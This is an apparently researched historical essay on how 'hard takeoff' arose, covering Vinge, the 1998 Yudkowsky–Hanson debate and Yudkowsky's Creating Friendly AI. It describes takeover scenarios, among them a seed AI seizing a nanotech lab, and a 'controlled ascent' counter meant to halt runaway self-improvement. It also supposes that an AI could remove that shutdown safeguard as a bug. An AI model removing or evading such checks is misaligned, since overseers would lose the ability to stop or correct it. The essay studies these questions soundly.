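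His other example was the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet in 2003. As Vinge remembered it, the worm reached every accessible target in the world within about 20 minutes. He suggested that if superhuman intelligence arose on a network, the change might be "something that would happen in an afternoon". Slammer shows how quickly software can spread through connected machines, but its copies were identical and did not improve. A hard takeoff would also need improvement at that kind of speed.

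Vinge told Orban that a hard takeoff was imaginable, but that he was not predicting one. Most of his friends who discussed the Singularity thought a hard takeoff "terribly unlikely". This sounds more cautious than his 1998 bets, in which he ranked a very hard takeoff first, but he did not rank the possibilities again in the interview, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind.

### Planning and the arms race

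In the 2003 text, the definitions follow a passage about human choice. Vinge argues that people can't prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only leave it to somebody else. But people still start the process and have some freedom to set its initial conditions. He writes that whether foresight could make any difference may depend on whether the takeoff is hard or soft.

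A hard takeoff would leave people almost nothing to plan with. It would come without warning, and they might not know what effect their actions would have. Vinge compared this to trying to set off an avalanche in a safe direction without knowing where to push, and he admitted that "the right guiding nudge" may be unclear for the Singularity too. He made the same point to Orban, saying that nobody could foresee which developments would be most dangerous at which time. He thought this uncertainty would paralyse some people and turn others into "fanatical suppressionists".

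The arms race was his worst case, and he returned to it at least four times. In the 1998 version, two countries have military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, and each believes that whoever finishes first will win for good. Each side spies on the other with better and better technology. The race speeds up until its final hours, "where very big chances are taken". Vinge thought this could be "a real extinction event". He raised it while discussing disasters that might interrupt technical progress, most of which he expected to have little effect.

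Vinge restated the scenario in 2003 with two "manhattan projects", named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The two sides might carry out the equivalent of decades of human-speed espionage in the last few hours, and both might surrender all human judgment to machines with very destructive goals. In the 2002 chat, Yudkowsky had asked the speakers what they would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI. Vinge replied that he struggled to think of surefire safety advice, but would bet on time-constrained arms races as the most likely to end in "hellish disasters". The 2005 slides also list a military race among the possible plots for a hard takeoff, along with a marketing success that may be accidental.

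In this story, the speed and the rivalry make each other worse. Two countries in a slow race could negotiate or inspect each other's laboratories, and a single project in a fast takeoff would have no enemy about to overtake it. When the race is both fast and contested, any pause to check the machine's goals might mean losing. The scenario also doesn't fit neatly into the contrast between local and distributed takeoff, because it has two projects close enough together for each to fear the other.

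A soft takeoff seemed to Vinge "much more amenable to planning and to thoughtful experimentation". He told Orban that if the transition took years, humans would probably benefit from enhancements along the way, and might become clever enough to understand what was happening. He credited Moravec with a version of this idea. The two had met at an AI conference in 1982, where Moravec agreed with everything Vinge said except the word "singularity". Moravec thought a participant would find the change smooth and intelligible, and he intended to "ride that curve".

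### Intelligence amplification as the safer route

Vinge recommends intelligence amplification on a page of the 2005 slides headed "Trying for a soft takeoff". Much of this work was already ordinary computer science. His examples in the revised essay include chess teams of a human and a computer, decision-support software that also takes guidance from its user, and networks that make a group more effective than its members. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

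He preferred this route for three reasons. Thousands of researchers were already pursuing it, many of whom never thought about the Singularity. It might let researchers keep up as events approached a runaway, because their own abilities would grow too. Together with the internet, it could also involve very large numbers of thoughtful people who might offer some "safe counsel".

Despite the heading, Vinge wrote that this "might not slow the transition", but could allow some thought and control while the transition was under way. He hoped mainly that intelligence amplification would bring the benefit of a soft takeoff, which is that people can still influence events, even if the transition was quick. He had also warned in 1998 that amplification itself could become explosive.

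In the slides, Vinge paraphrases an objection from his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis argued that humans are the product of evolution and carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" at the back of their brains, including drives that may be unnecessary and even suicidal in modern conditions. Designers who build a machine from scratch needn't put those drives in, so it could be much less destructive than an enhanced human. Gannis would add that if people were going to turn themselves into gods anyway, he would trust only one person to go first, and he would pat his chest to show that he meant himself.

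Vinge accepted all of this except the last sentence. He had used the phrase "bloody baggage" himself in the 2002 chat, when the editor Gardner Dozois hoped that the first superhuman minds would be enhanced humans and not pure machines. Vinge said that one could argue the reverse, because he wasn't sure whom to trust as an early "god like" human. In the revised essay he worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and admitted that the approaches he found were less clearly safe than he had hoped. He was sure of little except that people should consider his proposals, since they might provide more options.

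Vinge offered two ways to reduce the danger. The first was for governments and others to strongly encourage public research on amplification, since nobody could ban secret military research on it. The second was for as many people as possible to benefit as the work went on. He insisted that this was about more than fairness, because humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and technology could draw on it step by step. In 3:AM's *time will tell*, an undated interview, he said that humans had "a lot of potential for moral improvement", so he did not think the old drives were fixed.

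Neither remedy removes the drives that worried Gannis. Vinge's idea was to share the new abilities so widely that no one person's aggression could decide the outcome, but sharing takes time. In a soft takeoff, millions of people could receive an enhancement while the first person to get it was still only slightly ahead. In a takeoff of 100 hours, the first person might be too far ahead to catch before anyone else had started, and Gannis's question about whom to trust would matter a great deal.

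## The 1998 argument over sudden or gradual self-improvement

While Hanson was trying to get Vinge to explain his views on speed, he and Yudkowsky had a more detailed argument on the same list about whether an AI could improve itself suddenly. Most of it took place between 7 and 11 September 1998, and they returned to it later that month. They hardly used the word "takeoff", but they covered much of what people later argued about under that name. They started from Max More's comment on Vinge.

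### More's two doubts

Max More doubted both that human-level AI would immediately lead to superintelligence and that everything would then change within weeks. These doubts are independent; for example, an AI might far surpass humans overnight but still take decades to change the world.

Max More was sure that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, and he accepted that its builders could then run it faster. But he thought speed wouldn't supply better ideas about how intelligence works. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and they haven't yet used it to raise anyone to a higher level. One AI may think much faster than one person, but a community of researchers can divide up the work. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

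More also doubted that a superintelligence could change the world quickly, because it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower computers. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he allowed that physical change could come faster if advanced robots and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) arrived before the superintelligence.

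Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called the first doubt the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and so had an answer. He said much less about the second. He assumed that a superintelligence would soon acquire "rapid infrastructure", such as nanotechnology that could quickly build huge amounts of computing power. So he and More disagreed partly about the order of events. More thought a superintelligence without nanotechnology would have to work at other people's pace, while Yudkowsky thought it would soon invent it.

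### Bottlenecks and snaps

Yudkowsky took his answer from two documents he had just written. His message consists of extracts from *Singularity Analysis* (1998), which he subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses". That essay relies on "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long design for a machine that nobody had built. Yudkowsky (1998) announced a temporary version of the design in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, about an hour before he posted the extracts, and described it as about half complete. He credited More with prompting it, because he had tried to list the properties that would settle More's question and realised that the list needed its own page.

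The machine in the design is a seed AI. In November 1999, Yudkowsky said he had invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. He added that artificial life researchers might have coined the same term independently with a different meaning.

His model of how a seed AI improves has four parts:

1. Computing power and efficiency together determine the AI's intelligence. Efficiency means how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power.
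2. A more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code, so its efficiency rises.
3. Higher efficiency raises its intelligence again, and the cycle repeats.
4. Power stays fixed in the short term, or has a ceiling, even if that ceiling is the whole internet. It grows over months as people build better computers, and jumps only when the AI is clever enough to advance the technology itself.

The outcome depends on whether the gains shrink or grow from one cycle to the next. If the AI first gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence and each later gain is half the one before, the total (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …) never exceeds 20. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If each gain is instead one and a half times the last, ten cycles add more than 1,100 points. His "Transcend Point" is where the gains become large enough to keep the process going. The "Singularity Point" comes later, when the AI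 can also increase its own computing power.

In the intermediate case, every gain equals the last, so ten cycles add 100 points. Yudkowsky thought an AI would rarely stay in this balance. In a message of 8 September, he described the path of a seed AI as "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He expected slow improvement only when people intervened or added computing power.

The number of cycles in a snap doesn't determine how long it takes, because ten cycles could last ten seconds or ten years. Yudkowsky allowed that a snap might be slow enough for people to watch "in slow motion". The durations he gave elsewhere differ widely. In his invited comment on Vinge he wrote that the whole process could take a fraction of a second. On 18 September he told the list that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after a project like the one he had in mind produced an AI with superhuman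 technological ability.

Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, the overall design of the AI's mind. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. According to Yudkowsky, EURISKO's great weakness was that it couldn't program new subject areas for itself. A seed AI might stall at the same stage, but once it understood its own architecture, he expected it to "go all the way". He called his claim that this would be the last bottleneck just a guess.

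Yudkowsky answered More that an AI with every human ability would not really be at the human level. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue built into his mind. Whenever Kasparov wondered how to get a queen to some square, he would pause for a fraction of a second while the machine checked a million moves. An AI might have a similar advantage in programming. People have no special brain region for writing code, which Yudkowsky compared to learning geometry without a visual cortex. An AI's designers could supply the missing part. So he expected the snap to start below the human level, pass it rapidly and stop only when the AI could produce rapid infrastructure.

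This reasonably answers More's remark about cognitive scientists, who can't edit their own neurons. But the chess example is less convincing. Checking a million moves helps because the rules of chess define exactly what counts as a win. Nobody had a comparable test for whether a change to a mind's design would make it more intelligent, and without one, a fast programmer could spend a long time on bad ideas.

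### How an AI might stall at the human level

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky argues both sides of whether More was right, and twice says that More could be. He points to the roughly equal intelligence of all humans, which might be a coincidence or might mark a barrier that any mind would hit. Someone guessing where AIs would suddenly stop improving "could do worse", he writes, than to pick the level where humans stopped.

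He replied that people don't wire their own brains. Genes set up a process that wires the brain during development, and this process is much less clever than the person it produces. Any limit this process has reached doesn't apply to a mind that redesigns itself with its full intelligence.

He then considered how much computing power a seed AI would need. Researchers might write such inefficient code that even a crude seed AI would need a hundred times the power of a human brain. This would make the later jump bigger, because once the AI became as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence would occupy only 1% of its computer, and it could use the other 99% to become more intelligent.

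If human programmers were very efficient, the AI might reach the human level with a tenth of the human brain's computing power. With no spare power and no way to improve on its creators' code, it might stay there for years, "through two or three additional doublings of power". Yudkowsky thought it would eventually get past that level, within ten years at most.

He didn't explain where the ten years came from. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a rate he used later in the exchange, it would grow about a hundredfold in ten years. That is a generous allowance, but it assumes that more computing power would be enough to end the stall, and faster computers might not help if the AI were missing an idea.

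Yudkowsky's model allows for AI to stall at the human level for ten years and then improve suddenly. Whether someone calls the whole event fast or slow therefore depends on when they start timing it. The passage to superintelligence could take a decade from the first human-level AI, but only a day from the end of the stall.

### Hanson's lessons from past growth

Hanson replied on 8 September by asking where Yudkowsky got his conclusions, if not from comparisons with other cases of growing intelligence. People had been improving themselves for a very long time. To a six-year-old, a smart person is someone who knows and can do a lot, and by that standard modern people are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago. Scores on tests of individual intelligence had also risen dramatically. Hanson drew three lessons from this experience:

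- People make the large, easy improvements first. Smarter people are better at making any one improvement, but the improvements left for them are harder.
- Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no single creature improves itself on its own.
- Large, easy improvements are very rare. Most growth comes from piling up many small ones, and Hanson thought that attempts to write AI programs had taught people the same thing.

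He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long run of large, easy improvements to its own mind, when nothing similar had happened before. His invited comment on Vinge had already given examples of diminishing returns. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Computers had made engineers much more productive, but chips were not improving any faster because each new one was harder to design. The chip example is the closest to a seed AI, since computers were helping to make better computers.

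The lesson about easy gains is the strongest of the three, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's model. It implies that the gains in each cycle will tend to shrink, so every snap must end, as Yudkowsky agreed. But it doesn't show whether an AI would run out of easy improvements before it passed the human level or long after.

The lesson about social growth is a less reliable guide to AI. People depend on one another partly because nobody can learn every trade in one lifetime, and a program running on thousands of computers might not have the same problem. Hanson had good evidence about humans, but he had to assume that AIs would resemble them in this respect.

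Hanson didn't reject the idea of explosive growth altogether. In June 1998 he had published a paper in the *Journal of Transhumanism* arguing that the world economy has a slow mode and a fast mode. In its abstract, on the page *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he suggests from historical trends that the economy might switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half. He objected to the claim that one machine could do something similar alone in a few weeks.

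### Breakthroughs and plateaus

Later on 8 September, Yudkowsky answered that he had drawn his conclusions from the machine's design, which was his own, so he could explain how he expected it to work. He argued that past growth was a poor guide because nature contains no intelligence that enhances itself. He described human history, in which evolution improved people, as "A" being optimised by "B", and a seed AI, which would improve itself, as "C" being optimised by "C". He thought that even if people took control of their own genes, their path would look very different from an AI's.

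He also cited history as evidence. Over long periods, he saw human evolution as stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, though it might look smooth over the past 50,000 years. He saw the same pattern in AI research, where a few big successes, including neural networks and EURISKO, stood out from "a vast wasteland of useless failures". He argued that if progress came in breakthroughs even without a self-improving loop, adding one should make it even more abrupt. He still expected programmers to spend a long time adding computers and adjusting the code before a seed AI had its breakthrough.

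In a reply on 10 September, Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky was now using analogies too. He also argued against the claim that most progress in AI research came from half a dozen big insights. If it did, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson thought this was plainly false, and concluded that years of small insights must matter a great deal.

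Yudkowsky answered the challenge with five insights, each written in about a sentence. He compared them with general relativity, which he could state in two sentences but takes years to understand. In his view, relativity was one complex insight into the complex structure of science, not a collection of small ones. But he granted that the structure itself includes many small insights, which supports Hanson at least in part. A self-improving AI might also have to accumulate much ordinary knowledge between big ideas.

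Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions from EURISKO. Hanson noted that Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge. Lenat's next project, Cyc, was an attempt to collect common-sense knowledge in this way. Yudkowsky answered that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed in all its major goals. Even if Cyc failed, that would show that one way of collecting knowledge didn't work, not that a better design could do without the knowledge. EURISKO itself had stalled, which makes it evidence for bottlenecks but not for snaps.

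Hanson replied that the rise of the Cro-Magnons was sudden only by comparison with a million years. It changed how fast humanity could grow, but the number of Cro-Magnons didn't multiply by a hundred in a few years. He wrote that history might therefore suggest faster growth in future, but that this was far from supporting "AI gods in a few weeks". He also argued that human culture does improve itself, because adults can choose to change what they teach the young.

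Yudkowsky replied that evolution had raised human intelligence, which then advanced culture and increased population, but that intelligence hadn't sped up evolution or directly increased itself, so the feedback loop was never complete. If that is right, the Cro-Magnons aren't evidence for or against a snap in a self-improving AI. A week later Yudkowsky accepted this and called reasoning by analogy "worthless", including analogies that favoured his own side.

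That left him with the design. He said that he was simulating a highly abstract system, and in his message of 10 September he listed the stages he expected, in order. The AI would need to learn to form symbols, then get past the architectural bottleneck, then reach human intelligence, which would be easy to enhance. He put the next stage, a sudden jump to far above the human level, below a line reading "Begin guesses", so he regarded the most important step in the dispute as a guess.

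By 11 September Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about what their debate should cover. Yudkowsky thought people could debate either the behaviour of a specific AI or "battling analogies", and that nobody could resolve the second kind of debate. Hanson found the model opaque and its assumptions too unusual to stand in for whatever Vinge had meant. Yudkowsky replied that he was interested in a real event, not Vinge's idea of it. But he admitted that if the Singularity came through changes to human brains, his conclusions about seed AI would be "totally irrelevant", however rational they had seemed.

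### An attempt at equations

On 18 September Hanson asked what Yudkowsky meant by "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". He also wanted a measure of intelligence, since machines were already far faster than people at arithmetic without being more intelligent in general. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker could earn, and speed by economic growth. Yudkowsky had just written that he didn't know or care about rapid economic growth, so they had no agreed measure for testing their claims.

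On 24 September Hanson translated Yudkowsky's model into equations. He wrote P for power, O for optimisation (roughly what Yudkowsky had called efficiency) and I for intelligence. An AI that worked only on its intelligence would improve it at a rate C(P, O, I) that depended on all three. Two similar functions gave the rates for power and optimisation. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had listed a breakthrough as one logical possibility without showing it was plausible.

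In *Fwd: AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted the translation, with a small quibble about one function. He then claimed that if y is the AI's ability and y′ is how fast that ability grows, the equation y′ = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp" for any reasonable function f.

This claim is too strong, because his own message contains a counterexample. He gave T′ = T (in slightly different notation) as the equation for technology when human intelligence stays constant, and it produces ordinary exponential growth. An economy growing at 3% a year follows an equation of this kind. Its growth is self-sustaining, but the economy takes about 23 years to double, which most people would call neither flat nor sharp.

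Yudkowsky thought T′ = eᵀ was more realistic once technology could raise intelligence. Technology then becomes infinite in a finite time. Hanson answered that the equation needs constants, and that depending on their values, substantial growth could take centuries. In the simplest version, T′ = aeᵀ starting from T = 0, technology becomes infinite after 1/a years, which is one year if a is 1 and 500 years if a is 0.002. Neither of them could measure a, because the machine it described didn't exist.

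Hanson also described in more detail how easy gains run out. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can test and implement each idea faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it must try more and more of them to find one that works. Yudkowsky said this was the kind of argument he had wanted to hear.

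He answered that an AI would probably work much faster or much slower than people do. Programmers would run a version, and within a few hours it would either achieve everything it could or get stuck on work that would take centuries. They would then change the program and try again. But a century is nearly a million times as long as an hour. If run times were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, about a third of runs would take between a month and ten years.

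Yudkowsky also argued that human progress is fairly steady because society contains many kinds of mind. A genius eventually gets past each bottleneck, but no genius has enough good ideas to keep a breakthrough going forever. A single AI would lack this variety. He compared it to a world in which every physicist was a Newton, and physics stalled until they all became Einsteins at once. This is his best reply to Hanson's lesson about social growth, because he accepts that human growth is social and explains why an AI's growth might be less smooth.

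But it also makes the AI more dependent on people. Yudkowsky pictured a climber whose arms grow longer with every rung of a ladder. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few tries, it will probably hang there until a human boosts it. If many rungs are like this, humans will largely set the pace, and a series of tiny snaps could look gradual from outside.

Hanson replied that programmers would also try their best ideas for a new architecture first, so the same slowdown would apply to the larger steps. Yudkowsky said he had meant the levels that the AI pushes itself through, where each jump in intelligence lets it write a new list of ideas. On 28 September Hanson observed that they seemed to be "going in circles". He wrote that other growing systems also generate new ideas as they go, and that this had rarely led to growth faster than exponential. They resumed the disagreement on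 a blog ten years later.

### The word "takeoff" in September 1998

Neither man used "hard takeoff" or "soft takeoff" in these messages. Yudkowsky came closest on 12 September, when he wrote of the "relatively long takeoff time" of intelligence enhancement. He didn't say how long, but in his invited comment he had written that this slower stage, which he called the Horizon, could last a generation.

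Vinge's replies to the commentators, which include both takeoff terms, were online at least ten days before that message. Hanson quoted from them on the list on 7 September. Yudkowsky remarked on 11 September that Vinge hadn't disavowed his analysis, so he had very probably read the replies too and could have picked up the noun from Vinge.

Yudkowsky had already used "take off" as a verb in his invited comment, which was online by 17 August. He wrote that transcendence occurs when a cycle of smarter minds building still smarter ones "takes off, on a software level, and doesn't stop". *Singularity Analysis* also contains the noun, in a passage where he wonders whether he could reprogram his own neurons and suspects that he would accidentally cripple himself "before reaching takeoff". He left this passage out of the extracts he posted on 7 September, so it can be dated only to 1998, from the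 surviving copy.

Vinge's message about his three futures reached the list on 16 September. The next day Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't think of a major figure in the relevant technologies who had heard of the "Strong Singularity" but preferred "the Soft". He may have been adapting Vinge's terms, although he applied "soft" to the Singularity itself and paired it with "strong" instead of "hard". Hanson asked whether these figures all meant the same thing by a strong Singularity.

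## The Singularity Institute's definition of hard takeoff

Less than three years after his argument with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2001) defined "hard takeoff" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* as the Singularity scenario in which a mind goes "from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence" in "days or hours". No earlier definition that gives a length of time has turned up so far. Vinge gave no figure in 1998, and his figure of a few hundred hours seems to date from 2003.

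The Singularity Institute's definition of hard takeoff comes from the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design for an AI that would remain benevolent however intelligent it became. The Institute, a non-profit that began in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published version 1.0 on 15 June 2001.

The PDF edition is a later reissue. Its title page carries the Institute's new name, and its reference list includes a web page accessed in November 2012. The entry for hard takeoff ends with a link to the Institute's later website, so an editor changed at least that much. The term almost certainly goes back to 2001, because a section of the design depends on it and the version history records additions to that section on 12 June of that year. The exact wording in 2001 may differ, and an archived copy of the original web page would show it.

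### From five hours to a definition

Yudkowsky was describing very fast transitions on the Extropians list well before this. In August 1999 a subscriber asked what people meant by surviving the Singularity, and another, Eugene Leitl, answered that it meant crossing "a sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky disagreed and wrote that with a worldwide computer network, open-source code for a seed AI and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, it would all be "over before anyone has time to panic". He added, "Or at least that's the idea."

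That October he supplied a timetable. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, imagines that people have got used to donating their computers' spare time to a charity on the eighth of each month. On 8 January 2008 the charity is the Singularity Institute, which uses the donation to run a seed AI:

- At 9 a.m. the AI gets past its last bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself wholesale. The only sign is on a screen in one room at the Institute.
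- At 10 a.m. it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement and has it build an assembler, a machine that can make copies of itself.
- At 11 a.m. the assembler is quietly multiplying throughout the atmosphere.
- At 2 p.m. the Singularity occurs across the planet.

He offered this as a hope and as the way "we ought to run things". A year earlier he had told the list to expect between an hour and a year, so five hours was near the fast end of that range.

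By 10 a.m. the AI is already a "Newborn Power", Vinge's term for a superintelligence, and it spends the rest of the five hours changing the physical world. The glossary's definition covers only the rise in intelligence, so by that definition the hard takeoff lasts about an hour. The scenario is local in that the AI belongs to one organisation, but global in that it runs on spare computers everywhere.

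Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out a practical plan for reaching the Singularity. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared people would destroy themselves with nanotechnology first. The AI would be "initially dumber than human" and would redesign itself until it passed the human level. At first he thought no single project could afford to write such a program, so he proposed an open-source design and a whole industry to develop it. After the Institute began, he added a note that a private research team might manage alone. He also gave up on running the final program across the internet, which had been a major part of his vision, because it would attract regulation and protest. He hoped for "a rapid, quiet Transcendence", repeating his word from 1998.

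Neither of the 1999 messages contains "takeoff". Yudkowsky's earliest dated use of "hard takeoff" found so far is in *Creating Friendly AI*, which he circulated for comment from 18 April 2001. He may well have used the term earlier. The glossary refers readers to a companion document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, for more on hard takeoff. Both works grew out of "Coding a Transhuman AI", the design he had been writing in 1998 and split in two on 18 May 2001. He does not credit Vinge or anyone else with the term in the glossary.

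### What counts as a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky's definition describes what happens to "a mind", which makes it much narrower than Vinge's usage. Vinge would have counted a network together with its users, or a worldwide merger of people and machines. An economy can't undergo a hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense, however fast it grows. An enhanced human possibly could, but Yudkowsky was thinking of a computer program. His default scenario is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology as fast as the physical work allows.

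The takeoff can start well below the human level. Yudkowsky uses the term prehuman AI for anything from a specialised tool or an infant-like system to a fairly mature mind that is still substantially less able than a person. Measuring the takeoff from human-level AI could therefore leave out some or all of its early stages. He also calls human equivalence "ambiguous and arguable", because an AI might be far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

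A hard takeoff ends at either of two high levels, strong transhumanity or superintelligence. Strong transhumanity means a gap in intelligence like the one between a human and a chimpanzee. Superintelligence, in Yudkowsky's glossary, includes a weak kind like Vinge's, which is only human thought at a much higher speed. If a company moved an AI as intelligent as a person to a computer that ran it a thousand times faster, the AI would become weakly superintelligent within a day. It would technically meet the definition without improving its own design. Yudkowsky clearly expected self-improvement to drive a hard takeoff, but he didn't include it in the entry.

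He wasn't entirely consistent about the time either. In a table near the start of the document, a hard takeoff takes "weeks or hours" to reach superintelligence. Vinge's few hundred hours fit the table but are a little long for "days or hours".

The glossary has no entry for soft takeoff. The closest term, in the same table, is "slow takeoff", in which an AI takes months or years to reach transhumanity. Transhumanity is a lower threshold than superintelligence, so slow and hard takeoffs aren't strict opposites. An AI that took two years to become somewhat more intelligent than people, and one more day to become superintelligent, might count as both.

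The table compares what a cautious forecaster would assume with what a cautious engineer would. In Yudkowsky's example, the owners of a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic to estimate revenue conservatively, but its engineers should design for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster would assume a slow takeoff, but a cautious designer of a safe AI would assume a hard one, since a design that works at high speed should also work at low speed. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI running a city's traffic might endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence could endanger everyone. With about six billion people alive in 2001, a 0.1% chance of losing them all is equivalent to six million expected deaths, so even an unlikely hard takeoff would deserve as much attention as a traffic-control AI that was certain to be built.

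This argument justifies preparing for a hard takeoff without showing that one is likely. Yudkowsky separately says he thinks an "ultrarapid takeoff" is "actually the most likely scenario", but the engineering advice doesn't depend on that forecast.

He also lists speed and power as separate assumptions. In one row of the table, the cautious forecaster expects an AI to need human cooperation and work within the existing economy, while the cautious engineer assumes that it has its own nanotechnology and needs no human help. A mind could undergo a hard takeoff by the glossary's definition and still depend on people for electricity, although Yudkowsky did not expect that dependence to last.

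### Surviving the start of a hard takeoff

In the glossary's entry for near-human AI, Yudkowsky describes an AI that could deal with people as an equal, with each side having something to offer or threaten. In a hard takeoff, he writes, such AIs "would exist very briefly, if at all". People would have little chance to learn from them, or to correct a mistake in one before it far surpassed human intelligence, so the safeguards had to be in place while the AI was still primitive.

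Yudkowsky called a system "Singularity-safed" if a hard takeoff starting immediately would not automatically be catastrophic. His example of an unsafe system is EURISKO, Lenat's self-modifying program. He thought Lenat took a real but tiny risk by switching it on, because nobody had ever run such a system and its only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million, and later published a calculation showing that it couldn't happen. As far as he knew, nobody had regarded EURISKO as a risk.

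He also worried that an AI might be capable of a hard takeoff before its programmers were ready, in which case they would want it to wait. When a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on how much safety work its programmers have done. The longer researchers take to build an AI, the faster the available computers will be, so a takeoff could begin at a lower level of intelligence and go faster.

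Yudkowsky called this wait a "controlled ascent". The simplest version is a counter that tracks how many improvements a program makes to itself. In his example, a program like EURISKO normally makes 1,000 a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the system alerts the programmers, saves its state and shuts down. The counter has to check after every improvement, because "a lot can happen in an hour".

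Suppose the program starts at its normal rate of about 42 improvements an hour, and the rate doubles every hour. It would reach 50,000 improvements after about ten hours, and the next 1,000 would take less than two minutes. A programmer asleep at home could not stop it by hand, but an automatic counter could.

Yudkowsky preferred a gentler version that counts improvements nobody has reviewed. The programmers would press a button to approve all improvements made up to, say, half an hour earlier. They could all take a two-week holiday, since 14 ordinary days would produce only 14,000 unreviewed improvements. At 50,000 the AI would stop trying to improve itself but keep running, and it would shut down only if the total reached 51,000. Most alarms would be false, because a sudden burst of progress often peters out. He still thought the feature was worth having, because it would keep an AI left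 running overnight from becoming unrecognisable by morning.

He admitted that a few very large improvements might not trigger a counter that only measures quantity, and that an AI might become generally intelligent within its first 50,000 steps. An AI advanced enough to examine its own code might also notice the shutdown feature and remove it as a bug. Past that stage, he argued, the AI has to agree with the safeguard. Its programmers would teach it that too much improvement without outside guidance could make it harmful in ways it might not detect. The AI would then go from valuing further growth highly to slightly wanting to avoid it until the programmers caught up.

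Waiting for its programmers' input would eventually stop being useful even to a cooperative AI. It would understand them well enough to predict anything they might tell it, so their actual words would add almost no information. Yudkowsky called this point the "Bayesian Boundary". He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent, but thought that no well-designed AI could justify a permanent delay. If another project was in the middle of a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call the Institute's safety adviser, and he didn't want the adviser to tell anyone else, even Yudkowsky himself.

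A successful controlled ascent would stretch the transition from days to weeks or months, so it would not be a hard takeoff by the glossary's definition. Vinge had also wanted extra time, but for large numbers of people, while Yudkowsky's design gives it to one team, possibly in secret.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky gave his best-known illustration of sudden self-improvement in the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In the draft (Yudkowsky, 2006), dated 31 August, he says he knew of no major existing works on the subject to cite. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published the finished chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

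The comparison is with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile and others split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another. The chain of reactions dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

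Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, only rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction back. On 2 December the team pulled out the last rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 11:30 an emergency rod shut the pile down, although it was still below the critical point, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the control rod out by another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept rising.

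Yudkowsky contrasts a k of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. The two values differ by only about an eighth of one per cent, but the difference accumulates. Starting from 1,000 splitting atoms, the average number in later generations would be:

| Generations later | k = 0.9994 | k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 549 | 1,822 |
| 10,000 | 2 or 3 | About 403,000 |

For an AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. It plays the same role as the ratio between successive gains in Yudkowsky's 1998 model of snaps and bottlenecks. Programmers might raise k slowly and steadily for years, see little happen, and then get a huge leap from one more small change. Yudkowsky also argues that the slow pace of AI research does not predict the speed of a finished AI. Fermi's team needed years of physics to build the pile, but the working pile ran at the speed of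 nuclear reactions.

The comparison explains well how a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but it is much less informative about how long the effect takes. The later blog post *Why AI may not foom* makes this objection. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction doubles about every 1,155 generations. That takes about two minutes if a generation lasts a tenth of a second, and more than three years if it lasts a day. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this generation time as a neglected but pivotal quantity. An AI that had to run a month-long experiment before each improvement could be well above the critical point and still take off slowly.

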